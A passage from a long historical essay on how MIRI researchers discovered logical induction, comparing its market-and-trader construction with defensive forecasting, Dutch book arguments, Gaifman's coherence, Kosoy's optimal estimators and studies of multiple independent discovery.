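where H(W) is what its past trades are worth if W is how things are, and L(W) is what the new order would lose there. For example, take a trader with a budget of $5 that is down $2 in the worst world. If its new order could lose another $6 there, it may place only half the order, since it has $3 left. The factor varies continuously with the day's prices, so the fixed-point argument still applies.

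Nobody can know in advance how large a budget a successful trader will need, so the combined trader includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), which limits its possible loss to the sum of b · 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, or $2. If trader 10 succeeds with a budget of $5, the combined trader receives 1/32,768 of the gains, and a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. So if any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too. But the market's daily search keeps the combined trader's total gain to at most $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

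A program must be able to compute this infinite sum, so trader k joins only on day k. A budget larger than the most a trader could have lost so far doesn't affect its orders, so the program can treat all such budgets together.

Attaching rapidly shrinking weights to an infinite list is a standard technique. Solomonoff induction, which Garrabrant's group had tried to adapt to the Benford test, weights programs in much the same way. The budget is implicit in Garrabrant's original idea, in which gamblers start with finite wealth. By the end of the day, he and Taylor had a market that no continuous gambler could exploit, so they must have had some way of dealing with all gamblers at once. Garrabrant does not describe it or say which of them proposed it.

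### Traders too slow to predict the market

A trader with enough computing power can beat a market even if its trades must be continuous. Take again a sentence that is true exactly if its price on day n is below 50 cents. The market is a program, so a trader with no time limit can run it, learn the price in advance and place a fixed order to buy or sell. This order is continuous because it does not depend on the price, and it wins at least 50 cents every time. Every computable market can be beaten this way. The theory therefore needs traders that are too slow to compute prices in advance. One way to get them is to limit traders to polynomial time while allowing the market's own program to take far longer.

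The combined trader also needs a list of all the efficient traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so one can't compile the list by checking each program. Garrabrant and colleagues use what they call a standard trick, which is to pair every program with every polynomial f and run the program for at most f(n) steps on day n. If it has not produced a valid strategy by then, it makes no trade that day. The resulting list contains only efficient traders and includes each of them at least once.

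This takes only basic complexity theory, and since beginning work on the Benford test in 2014, the team had been limiting itself to patterns that fast programs can find. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time because it makes the proofs convenient, but the construction does not depend on that choice, or even on logic. Given a list of traders and a source of facts, the same method would learn to predict the pixels of a webcam image.

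### Who would profit if it failed

Each of the other properties can be derived from the criterion by finding a trader that would profit if the property failed. For example, suppose that φ can't be disproved but its price sinks to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents and so on. It spends at most $1 in total, while the number of shares it holds grows without limit.

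If φ can't be proved either, these shares will never pay out. The trader still exploits the market, because the definition values its holdings in every plausible world, and there is always a plausible world in which φ is true and each share is worth a dollar. If the definition counted only money paid out, the trader would gain nothing and this proof would fail. Garrabrant described his February idea only in terms of "infinite returns", which leaves open how to value a bet that never pays. Some of the work of the next six months may have gone into settling such questions.

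The two original goals are closely related, as one derivation shows. The team had first used the revised version of Demski's prior to give hard theorems high probabilities before they were proved. In logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues derive this property from the frequency result in a few lines. Every sentence in a series of theorems is true, so the frequency of truths is 100% in any selection from it, and the trader that profits from wrong frequencies profits from any price that stays below $1.

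Other properties required more care even to state. One might want a reasoner who learns that she will later give φ a probability of at least 50% to give it at least 50% now. That fails if φ is true exactly when her later probability is below 50%, because what she has learned implies that φ is false. The self-trust theorem replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, so the reasoner responds to her later probability only with limited precision.

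This work took the five authors about six months and fills most of a paper of more than 120 pages. Much of it is routine for someone trained in logic, in that the method is known and the question is which trader to build. Some of the proofs, however, need considerable machinery. These extra properties were not needed for the discovery, but they account for much of its importance.

### How the steps depend on one another

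| Step | Knowledge required | Who supplied it | Routine for a specialist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unifying observation | Dutch books, betting on frequencies, both goals | Garrabrant | Easy to check, apparently hard to think of |
| Continuity and safe prices | Fixed-point theorems | Taylor had the idea, and she and Garrabrant proved it | Yes, in economics or game theory |
| Budgets and combination | Weighted mixtures, as in Solomonoff induction | Probably Garrabrant and Taylor | Yes |
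| Limit on computing time | Basic complexity theory | Carried over from the Benford work | Yes |
| Other properties | Mathematical logic, self-reference, probability | All five authors | Mostly, but long |

The last column is a judgment about people, which the proofs alone can't support. But the proofs do show that the theory has two halves that hardly depend on each other. The construction of the market doesn't use frequencies or the laws of probability, and the derivations of the properties apply to any market that satisfies the criterion, however it works inside. Someone could have begun with the construction, as a theorem about markets and lists of continuous traders, and noticed only later that such a market passes the Benford test. Garrabrant's observation would then have been a corollary instead of the starting point.

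Garrabrant needed nine months to get from the goal to the observation, though he spent part of that time on subgoals and on writing papers. He and Taylor then proved in less than a day that a suitable market exists. The difference in time may overstate how much harder the observation was, since the proof was quick partly because people in MIRI's office already knew the right theorem. A group without that knowledge might have needed months to find the same proof.

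*Bounded Oracle Induction* suggests that researchers could have derived logical induction from reflective oracles in the first place, since Brouwer's theorem is a special case of Kakutani's, and it rebuilds the algorithm that way. Each trader spreads a dollar over the possible worlds. If the true world is x, the trader gets back T(x)/P(x) dollars, where T(x) is the amount it placed on x and P(x) is the market's probability for x. Suppose the market gives B a probability of 25%, and a trader spreads its dollar according to the market's probabilities conditional on B. It loses the dollar if B is false and gains $3 if B is true, as if it had bought four shares of B at 25 cents each. The market is a weighted mixture of such traders with different budgets, and it uses the oracle to look up its own probabilities.

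This is weaker evidence for an alternative history than it may seem, because the person who got from reflective oracles to a market that resists traders already knew the result. The most obvious use of the oracle produced no particular insight, and the version that worked takes its budgets and its combined trader from the finished theory. That version also relies on an unproved conjecture, without which it might lack some of logical induction's properties.

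## Betting and online-learning mathematics available before 2016

Garrabrant and Taylor proved in less than a day that a market's prices can be set so that continuous traders can't exploit them. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, had proved the same thing eleven years earlier for a forecaster who predicts one event at a time. They were working on the foundations of probability and on machine learning, not on uncertainty about mathematics. They and their predecessors had most of the tools MIRI's team needed, so it matters how many of those tools the team knew.

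### Testing forecasts with a gambler

Vovk and colleagues describe forecasting as a game with three players. On round n, Forecaster announces a probability pₙ for some event. Skeptic then buys sₙ tickets at that price, each worth $1 if the event happens (a negative sₙ means that he sells). Finally, Reality decides whether the event happens (yₙ = 1) or not (yₙ = 0). Skeptic starts with $1, and his capital follows the rule

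Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + sₙ(yₙ − pₙ).

Suppose a forecast gives an event a 40% chance, so a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens sells for 40 cents. A gambler who buys half a ticket gains 30 cents if the event happens. He may never place a bet that could put him in debt. The richer he becomes, the stronger the evidence that the forecasts are bad.

Skeptic is almost exactly the gambler that Garrabrant thought of in February 2016. The French mathematician Jean Ville had the idea of testing probabilities with such a gambler in 1939. Before him, Richard von Mises had defined a sequence of coin flips as random if heads has the same frequency in every subsequence that a rule can pick out without looking ahead. Ville found that this definition misses some defects. For any countable list of rules, there is a sequence that passes them all even though heads never falls behind tails in the running count, so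 someone who always bets on heads is never behind.

Gamblers can catch every defect of this kind. Suppose Forecaster takes his forecasts from a probability distribution over whole sequences. If that distribution is correct, Skeptic has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying his money by 100. Conversely, for any event with a probability below 1%, Skeptic has a strategy that multiplies his money by more than 100 whenever the event happens. If the event has probability zero, a strategy exists that makes him infinitely rich when it happens. So for every law that holds with probability 1, such as the law of large numbers, Skeptic can bet in a way that makes him infinitely rich if the law fails. Shafer and Vovk rebuilt much of probability theory on this basis in their 2001 book *Probability and Finance*.

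Garrabrant's irreducible patterns of 2015 resemble von Mises's definition, since they require true sentences to appear with about the same frequency in every selection that a fast program makes. He then replaced selections with gamblers, as Ville had done in 1939. De Finetti's work of 1937 contained the other half of the unifying observation, that a bookmaker can win money from anyone who bets according to incoherent probabilities. Neither Ville nor de Finetti was thinking about a reasoner who has to assign probabilities to theorems before anyone has proved them.

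### The defensive theorem and its proof

Vovk and colleagues then change the order of play. Skeptic has to commit himself first, by announcing a continuous function Sₙ that gives the number of tickets he will buy at each possible price. Forecaster chooses pₙ after seeing this function, and the capital rule becomes

Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + Sₙ(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ).

They prove that Forecaster can now ensure K₀ ≥ K₁ ≥ K₂ ≥ …, whatever Reality does, and call the result "very simple". The proof uses the same argument that shows every continuous strategy for a single sentence has a safe price. If Sₙ(p) = 0 for some p, Forecaster announces such a p. Otherwise, Forecaster announces 1 if Sₙ is positive everywhere and 0 if it is negative everywhere.

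The theorem turns laws of probability into forecasting methods. Suppose Skeptic starts with $1 and stakes 1% of his capital on each round, betting that the event will happen. His capital after n rounds is the product of the factors 1 + 0.01(yᵢ − pᵢ). Since ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² for small t, if his capital never exceeds $1, the average of yᵢ − pᵢ is at most 0.01. A forecaster who defends against this Skeptic can therefore be sure that the frequency of events will exceed his average forecast by at most one percentage point.

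He achieves this in a silly way, by always forecasting 100%. Adding a second Skeptic who bets against the events hardly helps. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on the method, describes a forecaster who repeats the last outcome. If the events are rainy days, he predicts rain with certainty after every rainy day and a dry day after every dry one. The number of rainy days he predicts differs from the actual number by at most one, although his individual forecasts may all be wrong.

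Better forecasts require a more demanding Skeptic. He might bet only when the forecast is close to 30%, tapering his bets smoothly on either side. Combining many such strategies, covering all forecast values, forces Forecaster to be calibrated, so that about 30% of the events he rates near 30% happen. Skeptic can also bet only in particular circumstances, such as on Mondays, which forces Forecaster to use that information.

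Vovk and colleagues tried a simplified version on a computer. It chooses the forecast at which its past errors balance out when rounds with similar forecasts get the most weight. On 1,000 simulated coin flips, it did almost the same as a standard rule based on the frequency so far. They then fed it 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly and later rose again, pausing near 50%. Finding each forecast took only ten halvings of an interval, whereas the logical induction algorithm is far too slow to run.

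### Calibration and the self-defeating event

The statistician Philip Dawid showed in 1985 that no deterministic method can be calibrated in the strictest sense. His counterexample is an event that happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%. The sentence χ uses the same construction, with a price in place of the forecast.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a way around the problem in 1998. Their forecaster randomizes, for example between 49% and 51%, and Reality has to choose the outcome before the forecast is drawn. Perdomo and Recht trace an influential line of research on calibration to this result. They list several extensions, including a 2003 result by Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster can be calibrated on every subsequence in a countable collection at once. There are only countably many programs, so that result already covers the kind of selection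 used in the Benford test, as long as the answers arrive promptly.

Defensive forecasting handles Dawid's event without randomizing. The forecasts approach 50%, and a continuous strategy can't respond very differently to 49.999% and 50.001%. Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision can detect the failure of calibration. Logical inductors treat χ the same way. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues suspected that continuity was "a general-purpose method" for avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. Forecasting researchers had been using it for a similar purpose since at least 2005.

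### How closely the two constructions match

The main parts of defensive forecasting have direct counterparts in the price-setting step of logical induction.

| Defensive forecasting | Logical induction |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | The market's program |
| Skeptic | The combined trader |
| Forecast pₙ | Price list Pₙ |
| Tickets Sₙ(p), continuous in p | Order Tₙ, continuous in the prices |
| Outcome yₙ | Truth value W(φ) |
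| Gain Sₙ(pₙ)(yₙ − pₙ) | Gain W(Tₙ) |
| Skeptic's capital never increases | The trader's total gain stays below $1 |
| A continuous function can't skip zero | Brouwer's fixed-point theorem |
| Repeated halving of an interval | Search through lists of rational prices |

With a single sentence, the price adjustment used in logical induction leaves p unchanged in exactly three cases: S(p) = 0; p = 1 and S(1) ≥ 0; or p = 0 and S(0) ≤ 0. Perdomo and Recht check the same three cases when they choose a forecast.

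The move to many sentences was not entirely new either. *Predictions as statements and decisions*, from 2006, allows outcomes richer than yes or no. Forecaster announces a probability distribution over the outcomes and can still prevent Skeptic's capital from ever increasing. An outcome could therefore be the truth values of a batch of sentences. The argument descends from a lemma that Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, then applied the method to experts who "second-guess" the forecaster, meaning that their advice depends continuously on his forecast. MIRI's traders are very similar to these experts, because they see the current prices before they act.

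In defensive forecasting, however, traders can bet on each event for only one round. Nobody can buy a ticket today and sell it next year, so the question of whether a price converges doesn't arise. The 2006 version can represent logical relations within a round, but not between a sentence priced today and one priced much later. In logical induction, every sentence stays on the market, and traders can profit from relations among all of them.

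Reality also announces each outcome before the next round, whereas a proof may take arbitrarily long. Forecaster's defense would still work with such delays, because a bet that can't gain under either outcome can't gain however late the outcome arrives. But the Skeptic who stakes 1% of his capital no longer knows what his capital is once he has a thousand open bets. If he assumes the worst about all of them, he soon has almost nothing left to stake, and his failure to get rich is then little evidence about the quality of the forecasts. Using the theorem to show that forecasts are accurate therefore requires gamblers designed for late answers, such as the trader who waits for one answer before betting again.

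*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that an ordinary prediction market on mathematical sentences, paying out on proof, would only predict which sentences are provable. If neither φ nor its negation is provable, tickets on both are worthless, and both prices should fall to zero. Logical induction avoids this by valuing tickets in every plausible world, which makes the pair worth $1. Defensive forecasting does not need this rule because it settles every bet within its round.

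The last gap is the class of traders. The 2005 theorem defends against whatever strategy it is given, and the 2005 paper says that the theorem's interest depends on finding good strategies. The paper uses ones that correspond to classical laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues used every polynomial-time trader at once. This was a small technical step, since the 2005 paper already mixes infinitely many strategies, but this choice of traders is why the prices respond to any pattern a fast program can find.

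### Markets that learn

Economists and computer scientists had also connected markets with learning. In the early 2000s the economist Robin Hanson designed an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at its current prices. If it has sold qᵢ tickets on outcome i, it charges

exp(qᵢ/b) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ/b)

for the next one, where b is a constant. Exponential weighting, the standard learning method that a reviewer had recommended to MIRI, assigns weights to experts by the same formula, with each expert's past gains in place of ticket sales. In 2010 Yiling Chen and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan showed that this is an instance of a general correspondence between market makers and learning algorithms.

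Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock. Its traders follow the Kelly rule, betting to maximize the long-run growth of their wealth. The market price is then the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose two traders have $1 each and give an event probabilities of 80% and 40%, so that the price is 60 cents. If the event happens, each trader's wealth is multiplied by the ratio of their belief to the price, leaving the first with $1.33 and the second with 67 cents. If they hold the same beliefs about the next event, the first trader's greater wealth raises its price to 67 cents, which matches the probability that Bayes' theorem would give someone who had initially trusted the two equally.

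More cautious traders in this model bet as if their beliefs lay between their own opinion and the market price. A trader who fully adopts the market price as their belief doesn't bet at all. This closely resembles Garrabrant's observation in November 2015 that a hypothesis can avoid losses by deferring to the average. But every trader in the 2012 model has a probability for each event and learns the outcome after each round, and logical induction requires neither.

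### What the team knew

The 2016 paper has a long related-work section and about 120 references, none of them by Ville, Vovk, Shafer, Foster or Vohra. Garrabrant and colleagues name some fields they had to neglect, including game theory and fuzzy logic, but online learning is not among them. They credit the 2012 market paper and describe their results as an extension of its idea, so they would have had every reason to cite a theorem that matched their own central step more closely. The most likely explanation for the omission is that none of them knew of defensive forecasting, or at least that nobody who did had noticed the resemblance.

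There is thin evidence that the logical induction team found the 2012 paper late, while looking for related work after the theory existed. "Logical Induction" uses the word "inspiration" for the Dutch book arguments, Solomonoff's work and Aaronson's essay, but says only that its method "bears heavy resemblance" to the 2012 paper. The related-work section of the abridged 2017 version leaves the 2012 paper out, but space was short.

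In *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant traces the continuity idea to reflective oracles, on which Taylor had published only months before. This also suggests that the idea did not come from the forecasting literature. If his account is right, the price-setting step was discovered independently more than once.

The team knew some online learning. Garrabrant used sleeping experts three months before the unifying observation, and the paper on unbounded delays discusses regret at length. When a reviewer complained about that paper's notation, Soares conceded that it was more unusual than necessary and explained that "we aren't natives to this subfield". That remark was about notation, so it alone doesn't show what the team had read. But one of the funder's advisers also wondered whether the complicated proof was due to "insufficient acquaintance with the relevant literature".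 The team seems to have learned the parts of the field it needed, including experts who abstain, without coming across the parts where the expert bets against the forecast.

Someone on the team may also have got the idea of using gamblers from work on algorithmic randomness. "Logical Induction" cites a paper on that subject and the standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity, which is closely related. One common definition in that area calls a sequence random if no gambler of a certain kind can get rich by betting on it. No one on the team has said that they drew on this definition, and they may have added the references after the discovery.

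Defensive forecasting was easy to miss. Vovk and colleagues presented it in January 2005 at a workshop on artificial intelligence and statistics, so machine-learning researchers could have known about it. Yet twenty years later Perdomo and Recht still call it "powerful and underappreciated". They use it to derive simple and nearly optimal methods for several standard problems, including calibration and prediction with expert advice. If specialists were still overlooking the technique in 2025, it isn't surprising that a small group of outsiders missed it in 2016.

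### Whether prediction markets suggested the idea

Prediction markets, where people trade tickets on future events and the price serves as a forecast, were popular in the team's social circle. Hanson, one of the best-known advocates of these markets, had blogged with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* before LessWrong grew out of it in 2009. Garrabrant had been posting on LessWrong since 2013 and had almost certainly encountered the idea that a price can represent a probability.

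There is no direct evidence that it led him to logical induction. In his history, he mentions gamblers and a market, but never prediction markets. The 2016 paper does use the term, but only to describe the finished method and compare it with the 2012 paper. Readers made the connection quickly. On 14 September 2016, a stock market speculator wrote on the *Bayesian Investor Blog*, "It uses prediction markets!" The remark shows how the completed theory looked to an outsider.

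Garrabrant describes the decisive morning in only a few sentences, so prediction markets could have influenced him without his mentioning them. But the details he gives fit a betting argument better. Like the bookmaker in a Dutch book, his gambler plays alone against whoever sets the probabilities, whereas people in a prediction market usually trade with one another. Prediction markets may have made it natural for him to think of probabilities as prices, but Dutch books would have done so too.

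### Old construction or new discovery

A specialist in forecasting could fairly say that MIRI rediscovered a known construction and applied it to logic. In their discussion, Garrabrant and colleagues name three ideas that they think make logical induction work, and defensive forecasting already had two of them. One is continuous trading, which Vovk and colleagues had in 2005. Another is that traders see the combined prediction and need not make predictions of their own. Skeptic makes none, and Vovk's second-guessing experts of 2007 respond to the forecast. The remaining idea is to merge Solomonoff's way of combining experts with Gaifman's way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, and defensive forecasting contains nothing like it.

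Most of what is surprising about the theory comes from that merger. The algorithm develops accurate beliefs about arithmetic from nothing but a stream of reports such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true" and "sentence 8,517 is false". To get this result, the team needed a way to value bets that may never be settled and traders that can handle late answers, and it could not have copied either from defensive forecasting.

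The eleven-year gap is little evidence that the application was hard, because the forecasting researchers were not looking for a theory of mathematical uncertainty. It is fairest to credit Vovk and colleagues with being the first to find the price-setting step, and Garrabrant and colleagues with being the first to see that it could solve a problem in logic and to work out how.

Two groups apparently reached the same step from different directions, which matters to the question of luck. If Taylor had not thought of reflective oracles that day, the team could still have found the proof by asking someone who knew the forecasting literature. Not knowing that literature probably made little difference on the day of the walk, but it may have delayed the team by months before then. Someone who had read Ville would have known from the start that a gambler can get rich if the frequencies are wrong,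 and would have needed only the Dutch book argument to bring in coherence. The defensive theorem also requires no assumptions about how outcomes arise, so it applies to the digits of π as well as to coin flips, while the team could prove its result on unbounded delays only for truly random outcomes.

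## Other attempts on the problem, and what a different team might have missed

The forecasting researchers never asked how to assign probabilities to theorems, but philosophers had been asking since at least 1950. In December 1967 the journal *Philosophy of Science* printed two consecutive articles on the question. In the first, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that, under probability theory, a person betting on a remote digit of π should compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In the second, Hacking proposed a weaker Dutch book condition for people who don't know every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the goal of matching frequencies to Savage, and one version of approximate coherence to Hacking. Early forms of both of Garrabrant's goals were in print almost fifty years before he noticed what they had in common.

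### A bookmaker who knows no more than the customer

Ordinary probability theory requires Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) whenever A and B can't both be true. Hacking required it only when the person knows that they can't both be true, and he required probability 1 only for statements the person knows. In his sense of knowledge, someone can know p, know that p implies q and know how to draw the inference, yet not know q because they haven't drawn it. He weakened the Dutch book argument correspondingly, allowing only bookmakers who know no more than the person they are betting against.

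Eells objected in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* (1990) that Hacking's test is too weak, because only people who know that they are incoherent fail it. Suppose someone assigns 90% probability to a complicated statement and 90% to another that contradicts it, without noticing the contradiction. Her bookmaker hasn't noticed it either, so he can't offer the bets that would expose her incoherence, and she passes.

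Eells also criticized the philosopher Daniel Garber, who had proposed in 1983 that a reasoner must recognize every truth that depends only on words like "and", "or" and "not", but may miss any other. Some of those truths are far too long for anyone to recognize, while "for all x, if x is F then x is F" is obvious, yet under Garber's proposal a reasoner may miss it. Eells concluded that what a rational person must recognize should depend on how complex the facts are. He considered how to measure that complexity "beyond the scope of this paper".

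Hacking and Eells together came close to the logical induction criterion. Hacking had restricted the bookmaker, and Eells wanted an objective restriction based on complexity. By then, computer scientists had been classifying problems by computing time for 25 years. But Eells wanted to measure the complexity of statements and inferences, whereas Garrabrant and colleagues limit the bettor's running time.

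Both philosophers also applied the Dutch book test to a person's probabilities at a single moment. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the person doesn't can then be sure of winning, so the theory must either require the person to know every theorem or exclude better-informed bookmakers. Garrabrant's gambler bets against a market forever, so the market can pass the test despite any particular mistake, as long as the same kind of mistake doesn't continue indefinitely. Switching to a test without end was probably the harder step for a philosopher, because the debate was about whether a person is rational now.

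### Probabilities over whole worlds

Logicians instead began by describing what a reasoner with unlimited time should believe. Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, developed the notion of coherence that the logical induction team later used. Gaifman and Snir (1982) explain coherence with a set of possible worlds, in which a sentence's probability is the measure of the worlds where it is true. According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the rules that Demski's prior obeys guarantee that its probabilities can be represented this way.

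Gaifman thus defined the target that a logical inductor's prices approach, but gave no way to approach it. In 2004 he addressed the problem of limited resources by proposing that a reasoner keep probabilities only for a limited set of sentences. This relaxes coherence but doesn't specify how a reasoner should learn from experience with similar sentences.

Gaifman also required a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general claim to be certain of it. Marcus Hutter and three colleagues adopted this condition in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012). They asked what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others. Their answer is coherent, never rules out a consistent possibility in advance and learns general claims from instances. Demski and Will Sawin, a mathematician then at Princeton, showed that no program can approximate their answer.

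Suppose P satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, each instance is provable by calculation and has probability 1, so by Gaifman's condition the conjecture does too, whether or not anyone can prove it. The same holds for every true statement of the form "for all x, x passes this check". If a statement of the form "there is an x such that for all y, the pair passes this check" is true, then some particular x works. The claim about that x has probability 1, so the whole statement does too. Adding one "for all" or "there is" at a time extends the result to every true statement of arithmetic, and every false one gets probability 0.

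If some program's outputs converged to P, one could define "φ is true" within arithmetic as "from some day on, the program's output for φ stays above ½". Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic contains no definition of its own truth, so no such program exists.

Sawin and Demski proved a stronger result at a workshop in July 2013, which MIRI released as a report in December 2014. They showed that if a computable method meets some plausible coherence conditions and becomes confident of true "for all" statements, it must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true statements of the form "for every x there is a y". The twin prime conjecture has this form because it says that for every number there is a larger pair of twin primes. Demski knew this result five months before he met Garrabrant, but a team that didn't know it might have spent years trying to satisfy Gaifman's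 condition.

### Two theories for reasoners with limited time

In June 2014 MIRI published Christiano's *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which proposes a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. His main difficulty was relaxing logical consistency enough for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences. Garrabrant and colleagues group his method with Hacking's, because both require Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) only once someone has proved that A implies B. They object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof. Christiano, unlike Hutter's group, had made the problem tractable, but he had no general test for whether probabilities respond properly to patterns that nobody has proved.

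Vanessa Kosoy came closer, starting from complexity theory. She wrote the unfinished draft on "optimal predictors", under the name Vadim Kosoy, that MIRI submitted to Open Philanthropy. Soares thought the mathematics looked impressive. He gave the draft a 25% chance of a good external review, more than he gave either of the papers that led to logical induction, and a 40% chance of a bad one, partly because of the prose. Kosoy and Alexander Appel posted a full version, on "optimal polynomial-time estimators", in August 2016, a month before the logical induction paper.

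Their theory concerns questions drawn at random. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A fast program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other fast program Q,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε,

where E is the average over questions of a given size and ε becomes negligible as the size grows.

This has a consequence for betting. Let S be a fast program that buys S(x) tickets on each question at the price P(x), with S(x) between −1 and 1, and suppose it gains c on average. Then Q = P + cS is also a fast program, and its average squared error is

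E[(P − f)²] − 2c · E[S(f − P)] + c² · E[S²] ≤ E[(P − f)²] − c².

No fast program can do noticeably better than P, so c² can be at most ε, and no fast bettor can expect more than a negligible profit. A rule that prices every question at 40 cents when 30% of the answers are yes fails this test. Estimates for mutually exclusive alternatives A and B also fail if they don't add up, because optimal estimates for A and B must sum, on average and approximately, to an optimal estimate for "A or B".

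One condition therefore covers both frequencies and logical relations, as Garrabrant's did. But it covers them only on average over random questions and guarantees nothing about any particular sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The function f must also have a value for every question, so the theory excludes undecidable sentences. In the general existence theorems, the program gets extra help, such as a short string of advice for each problem size. Kosoy had not taken the step of replacing the average with one endless list of sentences whose prices change from day to day and are judged by a bettor's running winnings. After 2016 Kosoy took up the logical induction construction and generalized it beyond logic, which suggests she did not regard her own theory as a substitute.

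### How often two people find the same thing

Kosoy's case raises the question of how likely it was that someone else would have discovered the criterion. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, a discovery depends little on any one person. Robert Merton went further in 1961, based on 264 repeated discoveries he had studied with Elinor Barber. He thought that discoveries were normally made more than once, and that most of those with a single discoverer would have been made again if the first publication had not led everyone else to stop.

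Derek de Solla Price noticed in 1963 that Merton's counts resemble what you would get if discoverers landed on discoveries at random, with an average of one discoverer per discovery.

| Independent discoverers | Merton's cases | Expected per 1,000 discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody can count them | 368 |
| 1 | Not in his list | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 |
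| 6 or more | 11 | 1 |

In this model, people make 632 of every 1,000 possible discoveries, and make 264 of those (42%) more than once. Most discoveries that are made therefore have a single discoverer, even when none requires special talent. People also miss more than a third of the possible discoveries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries are inevitable.

The psychologist Dean Simonton collected 579 repeated discoveries in 1979 and found that an average of somewhat below one discoverer per discovery fitted them best. The share of discoveries that are repeated depends heavily on this average. If it is 0.2 instead of one, only about 10% of the discoveries that anyone makes have a second discoverer. An average well below one seems right for logical uncertainty, because so few people were working on it in 2013. The model is also crude because it treats all discoveries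 as equally easy and relies on lists that historians compiled from famous cases.

Whether another team would have made the same discovery also depends on what counts as the same. The price-setting step of logical induction was discovered more than once, first in work on defensive forecasting. Complexity theorists have also found conditions like Kosoy's more than once. Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan used one in 2009, and researchers on algorithmic fairness arrived at another around 2018, which they called multiaccuracy.

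No independent discovery of the full criterion seems to have come to light, before or after 2016, although nobody has published a systematic search for one. The lack of one after September 2016 means very little, because anyone interested in the problem would soon have come across the solution. The informative period is the eleven months between October 2015, when the question of combining the two properties was public, and the publication of the answer. Nobody outside MIRI published a solution in that time, but very few people can have been trying.

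### Whether it could have come decades earlier

In late 2013, shortly before Garrabrant met Demski, Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, started a debate about delays of this kind with *The Inefficiency of Theoretical Discovery*. He asked why philosophers did not seriously discuss uncertainty between moral theories until 1989, when the tools existed in Jeremy Bentham's day, and why Christiano's system of probabilistic logic was not proposed until 2013, when its ideas went back to the 1940s. He concluded that theory often suffers long, unnecessary delays. He expected easy progress on problems that have no profitable application, that few people have worked on, that new tools have opened up, or that matter only to people with unusual views.

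One commenter replied that philosophy has an enormous search space and that solutions look obvious only afterwards. He challenged Muehlhauser to name an easy discovery that nobody had made yet. Another added that a path between ideas can look straight in hindsight even if it took a long time to find. Muehlhauser answered that researchers often choose topics to get tenure or out of momentum, but conceded that it is hard to tell what caused any particular delay.

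Steinhardt, who later advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI's papers, disagreed based on his own experience. Someone had already explored almost all of his promising ideas, and he had typically made progress when a problem needed several tools that were each rare in the field. He guessed that machine learning researchers use up most easy applications of a new tool within five years. He was also unimpressed by MIRI's quick results in decision theory, because they were about objects MIRI had invented. Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the importance of his result, but thought quick progress was unsurprising in an area with many plausibly important problems and few people to work on them.

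The history of logical induction gives some support to both Muehlhauser's account, which explains why hardly anyone was looking for a solution, and Steinhardt's, which explains why those who did look could fail. Brouwer's theorem, Ville's gamblers, Dutch books, coherent measures, Solomonoff induction and polynomial time were all available by about 1970. Hacking and Savage had also stated the problem by then, so MIRI did not invent it. That looks like a delay of more than forty years. But Steinhardt's account fits just as well, since the tools came from philosophy, economics, logic and computer science, and few people knew them all.

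The hindsight objection still has merit, because one can list those tools only after seeing the solution. MIRI came close to meeting the commenter's challenge when it published its open question in October 2015 and answered it within four months, but nobody had predicted that the answer would be easy.

In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson asked whether academic theoretical computer science neglects good ideas the way other institutions do, and thought the field had "some built-in advantages". Even if he is right, those advantages help only with questions the field has taken up.

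### If Garrabrant had never met Demski

Without the meeting, the team might not have had both goals in mind by 2015. Garrabrant could still have found Demski's method by reading, especially since Jeremy Hahn, in work for MIRI, compared existing proposals and judged Demski's the closest to satisfactory. He could also have found other collaborators, because Christiano, Hahn and Sawin were working on closely related questions with MIRI.

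Garrabrant would have had to find MIRI first, though, and he had been slow to do that even with Demski around. Without the group he and Demski started, he might have missed the visit that probably gave him the Benford test. He would also have lacked Demski's help with the revised prior. The same theory would most likely have come a year or two later. If Garrabrant had never gone to MIRI, logical induction might well have remained undiscovered at the end of 2018.

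### If nobody had thought of fixed points

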